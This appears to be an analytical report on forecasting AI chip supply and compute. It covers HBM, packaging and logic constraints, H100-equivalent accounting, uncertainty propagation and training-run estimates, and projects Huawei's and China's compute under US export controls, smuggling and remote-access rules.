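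An input could have been scarce even if the four designers used less than 100% of it. The rest could have gone to other buyers, sat idle or been an error in the estimate. In late 2024 the 36% of memory they didn't use included stacks that Chinese companies were buying before American export controls took effect, so a designer looking for more memory might not have found any. An average can also hide a shortage, as in mid-2025, when stocks of the simpler CoWoS packaging built up while the version for Blackwell stayed scarce.

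Epoch AI's quarterly estimates stop at the end of 2025, but 2026 can be roughly estimated from the reported growth in packaging. If capacity rose steadily from 70,000 wafers a month to 130,000 over the year, TSMC could package about 330,000 wafers in the third quarter. Filling them with B300s would take 1.5 billion gigabytes of memory, about twice the late-2025 supply estimated at $15 a gigabyte. HBM sales grew by 72% over the last three quarters of 2025, so doubling in the next three would have required even faster growth. Memory was therefore probably still the binding input in autumn 2026, though the evidence is weaker than for 2025. Wang's report that CoWoS was still "extremely tight" suggests that packaging was close to binding too.

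Logic supply is also tightening. *Measured from the feed* (2026), a paper on the environmental costs of AI video, calls logic a softer constraint so far but expects the move to 3 nm to raise AI's share considerably. If every package held two large dies, the same 330,000 packaging wafers would need about 254,000 logic wafers. That is 16% of the 1.54 million advanced wafers made worldwide in the third quarter of 2026, but it would be 35% of the 3 nm wafers if all AI designers moved to 3 nm.

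### Losing part of an input

Forecasters need the consumption shares to estimate the effect of losing a supplier. For example, the four designers were already using 97% of the world's HBM in late 2025. If a tenth of the total supply disappeared and every buyer lost the same proportion, the designers' AI chip output would fall by 10%. Even if all other buyers gave up their entire supply, it would still fall by 7%.

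Advanced logic is different because other customers use about 90% of it. If AI normally uses a fraction *a* of an input, a fraction *L* is lost, and AI designers can obtain at most a fraction *m* of whatever remains, then

output as a share of normal = the smaller of 1 and *m*(1 − *L*) ÷ *a*.

With *a* at 10%, the result depends heavily on who gives way:

| Advanced logic lost | Every customer cut equally | AI can buy half of the rest | AI can buy all of the rest |
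|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| 50% | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| 80% | 20% | 100% | 100% |
| 90% | 10% | 50% | 100% |
| 95% | 5% | 25% | 50% |

Multiplying a forecast by the share of TSMC's competitors, as in the quick estimate that losing TSMC leaves 10% of compute, assumes the second column, which is the most pessimistic. Prices give some reason to doubt that assumption. The logic in a B300 costs about $940 at $17,500 a wafer, while Epoch AI puts the chip's price at $43,000. If wafer prices doubled, Nvidia could cover the increase by charging about 2% more per chip. Few phone makers could absorb a doubling as easily, and they use many wafers that AI designers could buy instead. Apple alone probably uses more 3 nm wafers than the four AI designers combined.

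The last column is too optimistic for the first year or so. A chip designed for TSMC's process can't move directly to Samsung's, because the designer has to redo much of the physical layout and then test it. Contracts may also protect other customers, and governments may have their own priorities. Diverting other customers' wafers to AI also helps less as AI's share grows. If AI used 35% of 3 nm wafers, an 80% loss of total 3 nm supply would cut AI output by at least 43%, even if AI got every remaining wafer.

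### From chips to H100-equivalents

Epoch AI's sales data for the third quarter of 2025 give both the number of chips and their compute:

| Designer | Chips | H100e | H100e per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 1,032,000 | 2,373,000 | 2.3 |
| Google | 781,000 | 796,000 | 1.0 |
| Amazon | 575,000 | 388,000 | 0.7 |
| Huawei | 200,000 | 132,000 | 0.7 |
| AMD | 114,000 | 203,000 | 1.8 |
| Total | 2,702,000 | 3,892,000 | 1.4 |

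Nvidia sold 38% of the chips and 61% of the compute. Average compute per chip also changes quickly within one company. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of Google's chips, 65% more than in the previous quarter, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. But their total compute doubled to 2 million H100e because the newer chips were more powerful. A forecaster who projected only the number of chips would have missed a large part of that growth.

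The forecaster also has to use one definition of H100e throughout. A B300 counts as 3.4 H100e by total processing performance but only 2.5 in Epoch AI's sales data, which compares chips by their speed on 8-bit numbers. The 541,000 B300s that Nvidia sold in the third quarter of 2025 equal 1.85 million H100e by the first definition and 1.37 million by the second. Adding new chips counted by the first definition to a stock counted by the second would overstate Nvidia's growth by a third. The rest of this section uses the 8-bit definition.

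On that definition, a B200 and a B300 have the same rating, although the B300 has 50% more memory. When memory is scarce, Nvidia could raise its output in H100e by using the same memory supply to make B200s instead of B300s. Each chip would be less useful to customers, because running a large model depends heavily on memory. Epoch AI's newer index of capacity for running AI agents, which accounts for memory and the links between chips, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold. A projection in H100e can therefore miss much of the improvement in capacity to serve models and would miss part of the harm from a memory shortage.

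### From production to stock

Epoch AI assumes that logic is supplied ten weeks before the finished chips are sold, and memory and packaging eight weeks before. It therefore assigns 77% of the logic in a quarter's chips, and two-thirds of the memory and packaging, to the previous quarter. If memory deliveries stopped on 1 January, chips already in packaging would keep reaching customers until about the end of February.

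In a fast-growing industry, ignoring the lag also biases the totals. If output grows 2.6-fold a year, it grows by about 16% in eight weeks. A quarter's chip sales will therefore be noticeably lower than that quarter's parts could support, even if nobody wastes or stores parts.

Finished chips can also sit in a warehouse. Nvidia had $21.4 billion of inventory in late January 2026, including $8.8 billion of finished goods. Using a Reuters report, Epoch AI estimates that the finished goods included about 700,000 H200s that Nvidia probably meant to sell in China. Accountants value inventory at production cost, which is about $3,480 for an H200. Dividing the $2.45 billion value of those H200s by a selling price of $25,600 would therefore give a count of fewer than 100,000 chips. The estimated 700,000 chips equal 18% of the compute sold worldwide in the third quarter of 2025, and none of them were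 part of the installed stock yet.

Some chips may never be sold. In April 2025 the US government restricted exports of the H20, a much weaker version of the H100 made for China, and Nvidia wrote off $1.9 billion of inventory. Epoch AI divides this by the chip's production cost to estimate 600,000 to 700,000 H20s, which agrees with other reports. It thinks Nvidia finished most of them between January and April, from parts that suppliers had made one or two months earlier.

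An H20 counts as 0.15 H100e, so 650,000 of them would have added only about 100,000 H100e to the stock. But each one needed a package about as large as an H100's, and packaging capacity was limiting production at the time. The H20s used roughly 22,000 packaging wafers. If TSMC could have used that capacity for Blackwells instead, Nvidia would have had 320,000 more of them, or 800,000 H100e. This is an upper estimate, because the two chips use different versions of CoWoS and TSMC couldn't have switched all of its lines at once.

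A write-off isn't always permanent, either. AMD wrote down $800 million of a similar chip in the second quarter of 2025, then reversed $360 million of that in the fourth, after it received export licences and sold some of the chips. A forecaster who had permanently removed those chips would have undercounted the chips sold in late 2025.

After these adjustments, the year's supply can be added to the existing stock. Retirements barely affect the total while sales are growing fast. If sales grow 3.3-fold a year, chips more than four years old make up less than 1% of everything ever sold, and at 2.6-fold growth they make up about 2%.

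Epoch AI estimates that computing capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022 (90% interval 2.7 to 4.1), which means doubling every seven months. It fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the H100e sold in each quarter, so the estimate actually measures growth in sales. If sales grow at a steady rate for long enough, total capacity grows at the same rate. The data include AMD, Amazon and Huawei only from 2024, which raises the estimate slightly, since they accounted for less than 10% of production at that time.

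More recent figures are lower. Epoch AI estimates that the stock tripled during 2025, so two-thirds of the stock at the end of that year was less than a year old. It also estimates that the compute installed in 2025 was 2.7 times what was installed in 2024. In November 2026, Epoch AI reported that capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year. Growth seems to have slowed, although one year's growth isn't strictly comparable with a trend fitted over four years. Over two years, the stock would grow 11-fold at the older rate and about 7-fold at the newer one.

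### How the errors combine

Most of the numbers so far are guesses with a range. Epoch AI combines them by random simulation (the Monte Carlo method). In the shorter of its two analyses, it gives each uncertain number a triangular distribution, in which probability peaks at the most likely value and falls in a straight line to zero at the lowest and highest plausible values. It draws each input independently and takes the median of all the runs as its estimate.

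For a simple product, the forecaster can get nearly the same answer by hand. When independent quantities are multiplied or divided, the squares of their percentage errors add:

total error² ≈ error₁² + error₂² + error₃² + …

Suppose the value of HBM sales is uncertain by 8%, the price per gigabyte by 15% and packaging yield by 3%. The number of chips the memory can support is then uncertain by about 17%, rather than the 26% from adding the three. Most of this uncertainty comes from the price. Knowing HBM sales exactly would only reduce the total to 15%, so a forecaster should improve the price estimate first.

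Taking the smallest of three central estimates gives a forecast that is slightly too high. In the B300 example, memory allowed 2.33 million chips and packaging 2.75 million. If each figure has an independent standard error of 15%, there is a 22% chance that packaging, not memory, is the binding input. Expected output is then about 2.27 million, below the 2.33 million central estimate, because packaging can lower output but can never raise it above what memory allows. If the two limits were equal, expected output would be more than 8% below either of them. A simulation corrects this bias automatically.

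A simulation can't correct for a wrong assumption about how the errors are related. Independent errors partly cancel, so a simulation that assumes independence will produce too narrow an interval if the real errors move together. Memory prices, for example, probably rise in the same quarters that packaging is scarce, since strong demand causes both.

A modelled range can't include possibilities the modeller left out. Epoch AI's quarterly dataset uses a range of 8 to 14 weeks for the logic lag. The 16-week lag in its other analysis falls outside that range, partly because the two analyses count from different points in the wafer's production.

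Outside estimates help check Epoch AI's figures. JP Morgan estimated that Nvidia used 192,000 packaging wafers in 2024, while Epoch AI estimated 187,000. TrendForce put the four designers' combined share of HBM in 2025 at 95%, while Epoch AI put it at 90%. For chip sales, Epoch AI says most of its uncertainty intervals extend about 1.5-fold in either direction.

### From the stock to one training run

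Multiplying chips by their speed and by time gives the number of operations in a training run:

operations = H100e × 1.98 × 10¹⁵ per second × utilisation × seconds

Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's rated speed that the software achieves. At 40% utilisation, one H100e performs about 6 × 10²¹ operations in 90 days, so a run of 10²⁶ operations needs about 16,000 H100e for 90 days. A run ten times larger needs 160,000. That fits with an estimate by Epoch AI's Josh You, quoted in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, that 10²⁷ operations would take at least 200,000 GPUs. Training with 16-bit numbers would roughly double the number of H100e needed.

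It is harder to predict how many chips a developer will devote to the training run. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an estimate that a single AI company owns between 10% and 40% of the world's data-centre AI chips at any time. That share can change over the forecast period. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold in 2025 while the world's stock tripled, which would raise OpenAI's share by about a third in one year.

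The company then divides its chips between research and serving customers. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research and development and $2.7 billion on inference (running finished models for users) in 2025, so research and development made up 60% of the combined amount.

Most of that 60% isn't used for final training runs, which Epoch AI defines as only the runs that produced the released versions of models. Epoch AI estimates that these runs accounted for only 9.6% of OpenAI's research and development compute spending in 2024. The share was 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, two much smaller Chinese developers. The rest includes trial runs that developers use to prepare for the final ones.

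Putting round numbers through these steps gives:

| Step | Assumption | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| World stock | Sales to date | 15 million |
| One large developer | 15% of the stock | 2.25 million |
| Research and development | 60% | 1.35 million |
| Final training runs, averaged over a year | 10% | 135,000 |

Over a year, 135,000 H100e would perform 3.4 × 10²⁷ operations at 40% utilisation. If the developer released four models and divided this compute equally among them, each would get about 8 × 10²⁶ operations. Our World in Data's highest estimate for any model so far is about 9.4 × 10²⁶, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, so the result is plausible for a very large model.

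The agreement is partly luck, because the factors are so uncertain. If the developer's share and the number of models could each be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, the final runs' share by 1.5 and utilisation by 1.3, the estimate could be wrong by a factor of about three either way. This combines the errors as before, but with logarithms because they are so large. Including a 1.5-fold error in the world stock raises the factor only to 3.2, so a perfect count of the world's chips would hardly improve an estimate of one training run.

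Evidence from Anthropic suggests that such estimates also tend to be too high. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, published data on the company's models in December 2026 and wrote that public estimates of their training compute have typically been too high (*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and many took far fewer (see also 机器之心, *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*, 2026). These included models that advanced the frontier. The chain of round numbers above would have overestimated the training compute of each by at least a factor of eight.

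Within hours, one outside estimator, Vladimir Nesov, revised an earlier guess for Anthropic's Opus 4 models in the comments on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. The guess had been 3 × 10²⁶ operations, or about 50,000 H100s' worth of compute. Nesov halved the number of H100s, partly by assuming that the models had fewer parameters and less training data per parameter. Nesov also pointed out that the word "most" allows for Anthropic's largest models having used more than 10²⁶ operations, so the disclosure doesn't show that every estimate was too high.

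By Epoch AI's estimate, Anthropic's bill for computing and related infrastructure came to almost $10 billion in the quarter from July to September 2026. At an illustrative $2 per H100e-hour, a run of 10²⁶ operations costs about $70 million, less than 1% of that quarter's spending, so the low figures don't mean that Anthropic lacked chips. Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms, but also calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, since developers need it for experiments and for generating training data.

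Training compute also didn't follow chip supply at OpenAI, which used less to train GPT-5 than the earlier GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks competition left OpenAI too little time to train a larger model, so the company put as much additional training as it could into a smaller one.

The compute available to a developer is therefore an upper limit on its training runs but a poor predictor of their size. Forecasts that use it as a limit are more reliable. Epoch AI once projected that chipmakers could supply 100 million H100e for a single training run in 2030, with a range of 20 to 400 million. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* makes the weaker claim that chip production is unlikely to stop the largest models from growing at current rates before 2030, if investment continues. That claim could be right even if nobody attempts a run using 100 million H100e.

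Better data on how developers use their chips would help more with the last step than better data on suppliers would. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) presents estimates of how five leading developers divide their chip use among research, training and inference. Anthropic has also begun to publish how it allocates its compute, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*.

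The effect of a supply shock on final training runs depends on what else developers choose to cut. A company that uses 1% of its compute for a final run could lose half of its chips and still train the same model, just as AI chip designers could still get all the wafers they need if half of the world's advanced logic supply were lost. The company would have to run fewer experiments or serve fewer customers instead. Running fewer experiments would probably slow the algorithmic improvements that made such a small run sufficient, so the loss could still affect later models.

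## Projecting compute under sanctions: Huawei and China

Since October 2022 the United States has tried to limit China's compute by restricting sales of AI chips, memory and the machines that make them. Huawei, China's largest designer of AI chips, relies on the foundry SMIC, which can make far more processor dies than Huawei uses. But Chinese companies make very little high-bandwidth memory (HBM), so a projection for Huawei has to start from its memory supply. A projection for China also has to include the chips that Chinese companies import and those they rent abroad.

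### What the rules keep out of China

The American rules come from the Commerce Department. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) extended the first controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment, which the bureau had announced on 7 October 2022. By December 2026 the main restrictions were:

| Item | Restriction | Date |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips more powerful than the H200 | US normally refuses a licence | October 2022, extended October 2023 |
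| H200-class AI chips | US decides case by case | January 2026 |
| HBM2E and newer memory | US restricts sales | December 2024 |
| American tools for advanced chip lines | US restricts sales | October 2022 |
| 23 kinds of chipmaking equipment | Japan requires a licence | July 2023 |
| Newer immersion DUV machines | Netherlands requires a licence | September 2023 |
| EUV machines | Netherlands has never allowed a sale | |
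| Large amounts of compute rented outside China | US requires a licence | November 2026 |

The H200 is the newest Nvidia chip that the United States will consider licensing for export to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) limits this consideration to chips with a total processing performance below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 has a total processing performance of about 15,800, while the B300's is 54,000, well over the limit. Sales of a chip to China also can't exceed half the number that American customers have received.

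These licences produced no sales for months. Washington wanted Chinese buyers to use their H200s inside China, while Beijing told its technology companies to use Nvidia hardware only in overseas operations, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue*. The first deliveries came in August. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported allowances of up to 100,000 chips per company, most of which had to stay outside the mainland.

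*Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China* (Stan, 2026) reported that Nvidia still expected no data-centre revenue from China. Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips there in its third quarter, enough to buy about 94,000 H200s at $25,600 each. A forecast based on Nvidia's August guidance would have missed all of these sales. By mid-November, Nvidia had stopped shipping the chips and had left them out of its next forecast, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

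The equipment rules still let SMIC buy some older immersion machines from ASML. A bill in the US Congress, the MATCH Act, would bar ASML from selling or servicing chipmaking machines in China and put up to $9 billion of sales at risk, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). EconoTimes' *Dutch Government Pushes Back on Proposed U.S. Limits* (2026) adds that allied governments would have 150 days to align their own controls, and that the Dutch government was resisting in late November. For a two-year forecast, the servicing ban would probably matter more than the sales ban, because it would affect machines SMIC already runs.

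### From memory wafers to Ascend chips

Epoch AI's 2026 model of Huawei begins with two Chinese memory makers, CXMT and the much smaller XMC. CXMT is already the world's fourth-largest maker of DRAM, but it devotes little of its capacity to HBM. The model takes its wafer numbers from SemiAnalysis, whose latest estimates appear in Wang, Xie and Patel (2026), *China’s CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents*:

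| End of year | CXMT's capacity, wafers per month | Part used for HBM | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 265,000 | 5,000 | 2% |
| 2026 | 350,000 | 30,000 | 9% |
| 2027 | 420,000 | 55,000 | 13% |
| 2028 | 500,000 | 100,000 | 20% |

CXMT has a commercial reason to go slowly on HBM. Ordinary memory currently earns it a higher margin and holds more than three times as many bits per wafer. The prospectus for its share sale doesn't mention HBM at all. Wang and colleagues expect the rise to 100,000 wafers partly because they think the Chinese government will push for it.

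CXMT also loses most of the HBM it tries to make. Wang and colleagues assume that 35% of the memory dies work and that 70% of those survive stacking and packaging, so about a quarter of the memory on a wafer ends up in a usable stack. Those yields are for stacks of eight dies and would be lower for taller stacks.

Epoch AI treats the wafer numbers as monthly rates reached at the end of each year and allows five months between starting a memory wafer and finishing a chip. Together, these assumptions cut the estimated supply of memory wafers for Huawei's 2026 chips by a factor of four, from 360,000 (12 × 30,000) to about 90,000. Assuming steady growth during the year gives a similar total, with about 86,000 wafers started between January and July and a smaller number in late 2025.

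Huawei has to share CXMT's memory with other Chinese chip designers. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei gets 75% of it in 2026, 70% in 2027 and 65% in 2028. It also assumes that XMC makes a tenth as much memory as CXMT and that Huawei gets all of XMC's output.

The chip that uses this memory is the Ascend 950DT, which in its smaller version has 96 gigabytes in four stacks of eight dies. The table works through the whole chain with the yields from SemiAnalysis, the 80% packaging yield that Epoch AI uses for Huawei's older chips, and an illustrative 500 memory dies per wafer:

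| Step | Assumption | Result |
|---|---|---|
| CXMT wafers available for 2026 chips | 360,000 ÷ 4 | 90,000 |
| Huawei's part, including XMC | 75% + 10% | 76,500 |
| Memory dies | 500 per wafer | 38.3 million |
| Dies in working stacks | 35% × 70% | 9.4 million |
| Sets of memory | 32 dies per chip | 293,000 |
| Finished 950DTs | 80% packaging yield | 234,000 |

Epoch AI's median estimate is 240,000 chips. The agreement is partly luck, since a real wafer could easily hold 10% more or fewer dies. Yield matters more than the die count, and if 35% of the memory survived instead of 24.5%, Huawei could finish about 335,000 chips.

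Processor dies don't limit production in the same way. If half of SMIC's 400 mm² dies work, and about a third of the older 665 mm² dies do, assuming evenly spread defects, then making all the Ascends in the 2026 estimate would take around 7,000 logic wafers a month. In SemiAnalysis, Patel and colleagues estimate that SMIC could already make 45,000 wafers a month at 7 nm and below at the end of 2025.

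### The other memory in Huawei's chips

The Chinese HBM supports less than a sixth of Huawei's output. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce 1.5 million Ascends in 2026, with memory from several other sources. It counts an Ascend 950 of either type as about 0.5 H100e. Its total of 880,000 H100e therefore implies about 0.8 H100e for each 910C, the 2025 model.

| Memory | Chip | Units | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
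| Chinese memory other than HBM | 950PR | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| Older foreign stock | 910C | 430,000 | 340,000 |
| Chinese HBM | 950DT | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| Smuggled HBM | 950DT | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1,500,000 | 880,000 |

Chips with foreign memory make up 34% of the total but 43% of the compute, because the 910C has larger processor dies than its successor. When the old stock of foreign memory runs out, Huawei will lose its most powerful chips by this measure.

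Half of the units are 950PRs, which probably use something close to LPDDR, the low-power memory found in phones. The evidence for this is indirect. A purported photograph of the chip shows the memory too far from the processor dies for HBM, and CXMT was making far more LPDDR than HBM when production began. The 950PR's memory bandwidth is 1.6 terabytes per second, compared with 4 for the 950DT.

Huawei designed the 950PR for prefill, the stage in which a model processes a user's prompt. Prefill needs a lot of arithmetic for each byte of memory traffic, so slow memory limits it less than it limits generating the answer. An H100e figure counts the 950PR's full arithmetic capacity, so it overstates the chip's value for most other work. A forecaster interested in training should probably apply a heavy discount to the 380,000 H100e in the first row.

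The foreign stock dates mostly from 2024. Chinese companies obtained about 13 million HBM stacks, 11.4 million of them directly from Samsung, according to Patel and colleagues. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei got 80% of the total, or 10.4 million stacks. Huawei's late-2024 and 2025 production included 300,000 chips with four stacks each and 610,000 with eight. At an 80% packaging yield, those chips used 7.6 million stacks. The remaining 2.8 million are enough for 280,000 more 910Cs. The other 150,000 chips in the estimate come from HBM that Epoch AI thinks Huawei smuggled in during 2025, which let it save some of the stock for 2026.

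The same calculation shows why an estimate of a stockpile should account for packaging losses. Patel and colleagues say that 13 million stacks are enough for 1.6 million 910Cs, which assumes eight stacks per chip and no losses. If a fifth of packages fail, the stacks are enough for only 1.3 million.

Epoch AI reports that Huawei got its stock of TSMC processor dies by buying roughly $500 million of 7 nm wafers in 2024 through the company Sophgo. At an illustrative $10,000 a wafer, that pays for 50,000 wafers. Each wafer has room for about 80 Ascend dies, so the 2.9 million dies Huawei received imply a yield of around 72%, which is plausible for TSMC's mature 7 nm process. Patel and colleagues expected this stock to run out by the middle of 2026. By then SMIC could replace the dies, but CXMT couldn't yet replace the memory.

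The smuggling estimate is the weakest number in the table. Two distributors of Samsung memory, CoAsia and Faraday, publish their revenue every month, and analysts suspect that sudden rises came from selling restricted HBM to China. Epoch AI treats revenue above the normal level as smuggling and divides it by $15 a gigabyte to estimate how much memory was smuggled, a result it calls speculative. Patel and colleagues thought this route had closed in 2025, but Wang and colleagues describe others. Some companies send HBM to China inside partly assembled modules that the rules don't treat as finished chips, and Chinese firms then remove the memory and repackage it.

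Even a large error here would change the 2026 total only slightly. The 80,000 chips need about 9.6 million gigabytes of memory, worth $144 million at $15 a gigabyte. If the true flow were three times as large, Huawei's output would be about 9% higher.

Huawei itself expects to ship 1.5 million Ascends, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Epoch AI cites. A more independent check is Huawei's revenue from AI processors, which Tom's Hardware reports the company expects to rise from $7.5 billion in 2025 to about $12 billion in 2026. The 2025 revenue works out to about $9,400 for each of that year's 800,000 chips. At the same average price, $12 billion would pay for 1.28 million chips, 15% below the 1.5 million estimate. The 950PR's cheaper memory could explain the difference, although demand has raised the chip's price by about 20%.

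### A quarter of the chips and under 4% of the compute

Nvidia will produce 5.9 million chips in 2026, on the same model, and they amount to 23 million H100e. The comparison with Huawei has two parts:

| | Huawei | Nvidia | Huawei ÷ Nvidia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 1.5 million | 5.9 million | 25% |
| H100e per chip | 0.59 | 3.9 | 15% |
| H100e | 0.88 million | 23 million | 3.8% |

Comparing only unit sales would overstate Huawei's size relative to Nvidia more than sixfold. Epoch AI's uncertainty ranges allow a share of up to 6%.

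The Nvidia figure deserves as much scrutiny as the Huawei one because it assumes Nvidia will get 52% of the world's HBM output in 2026. Epoch AI separately estimated that Nvidia got 69% of HBM by value in 2025. A fall is plausible because Google and others are buying more memory, and a share by value may differ from a share of output. If Nvidia still got 69% of output in 2026, it could make about 31 million H100e and Huawei's share would be 2.9%.

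H100e also leaves out software. When the Chinese AI company DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascends, it couldn't complete a training run even with help from Huawei's engineers, and it went back to Nvidia. DeepSeek has since adapted its V4 model to run on Ascends, which is easier than training a model on them. Huawei does connect more chips into one system than Nvidia does, and it plans systems of up to 15,488 chips by the end of 2027. Larger systems could partly make up for weaker chips, but Huawei hasn't published the measurements needed to tell how much.

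### The projection to 2028 and 2030

For later years, Epoch AI counts only chips with Chinese-made HBM. On that basis, Huawei would produce about 1 million H100e in 2028, compared with nearly 100 million for Nvidia.

The 4% and 1% shares of Nvidia's output are not comparable, because the 4% includes the 950PR, the foreign stock and the smuggled memory, all of which the 1% leaves out. Chinese HBM alone supports about 120,000 H100e in 2026, or 0.5% of Nvidia's output, so on that basis Huawei's share doubles from 0.5% to 1%.

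The narrower basis may be too strict. If Huawei still made 750,000 chips without HBM in 2028, each as fast as the Ascend 960, which should count as about 1 H100e, its total would rise from 1 million to 1.75 million H100e. Huawei's published roadmap shows no plan for such chips, but it could change if memory is scarce.

The gap between the two companies is the product of two ratios:

compute gap = gap in usable HBM × gap in compute per gigabyte

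| | Usable HBM | Compute per gigabyte | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 73 times | 2.7 times | about 200 times |
| 2028 | 11 times | 9 times | about 100 times |

The 11-fold gap between Nvidia and Huawei in usable HBM reflects both wafer counts and yields, because usable HBM is memory that has survived every stage of production. Wang and colleagues project that CXMT will have about 12% of the world's HBM wafers in 2028. Huawei's share, including XMC, would be about 9%, compared with Epoch AI's figure of 44% for Nvidia. Nvidia would then have roughly five times as many wafers as Huawei, and CXMT's lower yields and later start would account for the rest of the gap.

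On a logarithmic scale, memory accounts for 81% of the gap between Huawei and Nvidia in 2026 and 52% in 2028. Epoch AI describes this as a shift in Huawei's constraint from memory towards the performance of each chip. That is true of the comparison with Nvidia, but memory limits how many chips Huawei can make throughout the model. If CXMT doubled its HBM output in 2028, Huawei could make twice as many chips.

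Compute per gigabyte depends partly on how much HBM Nvidia puts in Rubin Ultra, its main product for 2028. Nvidia hasn't decided, and the amount could be anywhere from 192 gigabytes to a terabyte. The model uses 256. With 512 gigabytes, Nvidia would get half as many chips from the same memory, which would roughly halve its lead per gigabyte and cut the overall gap from about 100 times to about 50. Recent reports instead suggest less memory in each chip. Even at the extremes of Epoch AI's ranges, the gap stays above 20 times.

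Huawei compares better with Nvidia on memory bandwidth than on arithmetic performance. On the same HBM-only basis, it would ship total memory bandwidth equal to 1.4% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 3.2% in 2028. These figures are more relevant to running models for users than the arithmetic ones.

Epoch AI's projection for 2030 is only a rough scenario. It assumes that China can start 2 million DRAM wafers a month by then and that 30% of them go to HBM, 18 times as many HBM wafers as at the end of 2026. Huawei would then make 12 to 18 million H100e, or 12 to 18% of what Nvidia is likely to make in 2028. Other analysts expect a capacity of 1.4 million wafers a month, which would lower the range to about 8 to 13 million. The scenario also relies on the Ascend 980, which has no published specifications. The increase from 1 million H100e in 2028 to more than 12 million in 2030 should therefore count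 as an upper estimate.

### Ten times the memory by smuggling

Because nobody knows how much HBM reaches China illegally, Epoch AI tested an extreme case in which Huawei smuggles ten times as much usable HBM in 2028 as it gets from Chinese factories. Huawei's output would rise from just under 1 million H100e to about 11 million, or 11% of Nvidia's.

That much memory would cost more than $40 billion at $15 a gigabyte. The world spent about $35 billion on HBM in 2025, so smuggling on this scale would be very hard to hide and even harder to supply. If Huawei smuggled as much memory as it got from Chinese factories, which would still be an enormous operation, its output would be about 2% of Nvidia's.

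The test also assumes that Huawei can get enough processor dies. The Ascend 960 should be twice as fast as the 950 on the same SMIC process, so it probably needs about twice the silicon. If half of the dies work, making 11 million 960s would take around 65,000 wafers a month, most of the 80,000 that Patel and colleagues expect SMIC to have at 7 nm and below in 2027. Huawei could run out of processor dies before it had used all the smuggled memory.

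### Compute that Huawei doesn't make

Cambricon, Biren, Baidu and Alibaba also design AI chips in China, and they get the CXMT memory that Huawei doesn't. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei accounts for 80% of Chinese AI chip production, measured by compute. If that share holds in 2026, total Chinese production, including Huawei's, will be about 1.1 million H100e.

Nvidia's licensed sales add about 94,000 H100e to China's total compute for the quarter in which they occurred. Selling China the roughly 700,000 H200s in Nvidia's inventory early in 2026 would have added almost as much compute as Huawei's entire output for the year. Decisions in Washington and Beijing about one imported chip can therefore change China's total as much as several years of work at CXMT.

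Smuggled chips are harder to count than smuggled memory. In its data on who owns AI chips, Epoch AI estimates China's purchases from Nvidia's reported revenue and doesn't explicitly model smuggling. A total based on those data will be too low by an unknown amount.

Chinese companies also rent chips in other countries. A Malaysian data centre that serves a Chinese AI developer adds to the stock of chips in Malaysia but to the compute China can use, so a forecaster has to decide whether to measure the chips located in a country or the compute available to its companies. American rules left this route open for a long time. They required a licence to sell advanced chips to a Chinese company's foreign subsidiary, but the company could avoid this requirement by renting chips from someone else. The government confirmed the licence requirement on 31 May 2026, according to CM Trade Law's *BIS confirms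 advanced chip license requirements* (2026).

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) closed much of that gap on 19 November. It requires a licence to supply chips to any data centre that provides a significant amount of compute to companies headquartered in China. It also requires a licence for most exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on.

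The threshold is a total processing performance of 12 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That equals about 760 H100s, or three racks of B300s. A training run of 10²⁶ operations needs about 16,000 H100 equivalents for 90 days, so a company would have to spread it over 21 data centres to stay under the limit. As written, the rule counts data centres that share work as one, so splitting the run would not avoid the limit.

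Data centres that already rent this much to Chinese companies have 90 days to get a licence, until 17 February 2027. The rule exempts systems that recommend products or posts, so some of the capacity will stay available whatever happens to the licence applications. A forecast made before February needs at least two cases, one in which Chinese companies keep their rented compute and one in which they lose most of it. Unlike a ban on memory, this rule can reduce the compute they use within months, because it applies to chips that are already running.

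ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates China's total at about 2.7 million H100e by adding up chip shipments, reported smuggling, Chinese production and rented Western cloud capacity. Its author, Aqib Zakaria, stresses how variable the estimate is. A colleague at ChinaTalk then estimated how much compute China's AI workloads would need and got 2.8 million H100e. This is weak support for the first estimate, because the colleague relied on more guesswork and already knew the first estimate.

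Other totals are lower. Tao (2025), in *China's AI compute centers*, cites a Chinese figure of 788 exaflops at 16-bit precision for June 2025, or about 800,000 H100s. That figure presumably leaves out chips abroad, and perhaps smuggled ones too. Tao also cites an Epoch AI estimate that China has roughly 15% of the world's AI compute, which would be 2.25 million H100e out of the 15 million in Epoch AI's worldwide sales data. These totals are for different dates, so part of the difference is growth.

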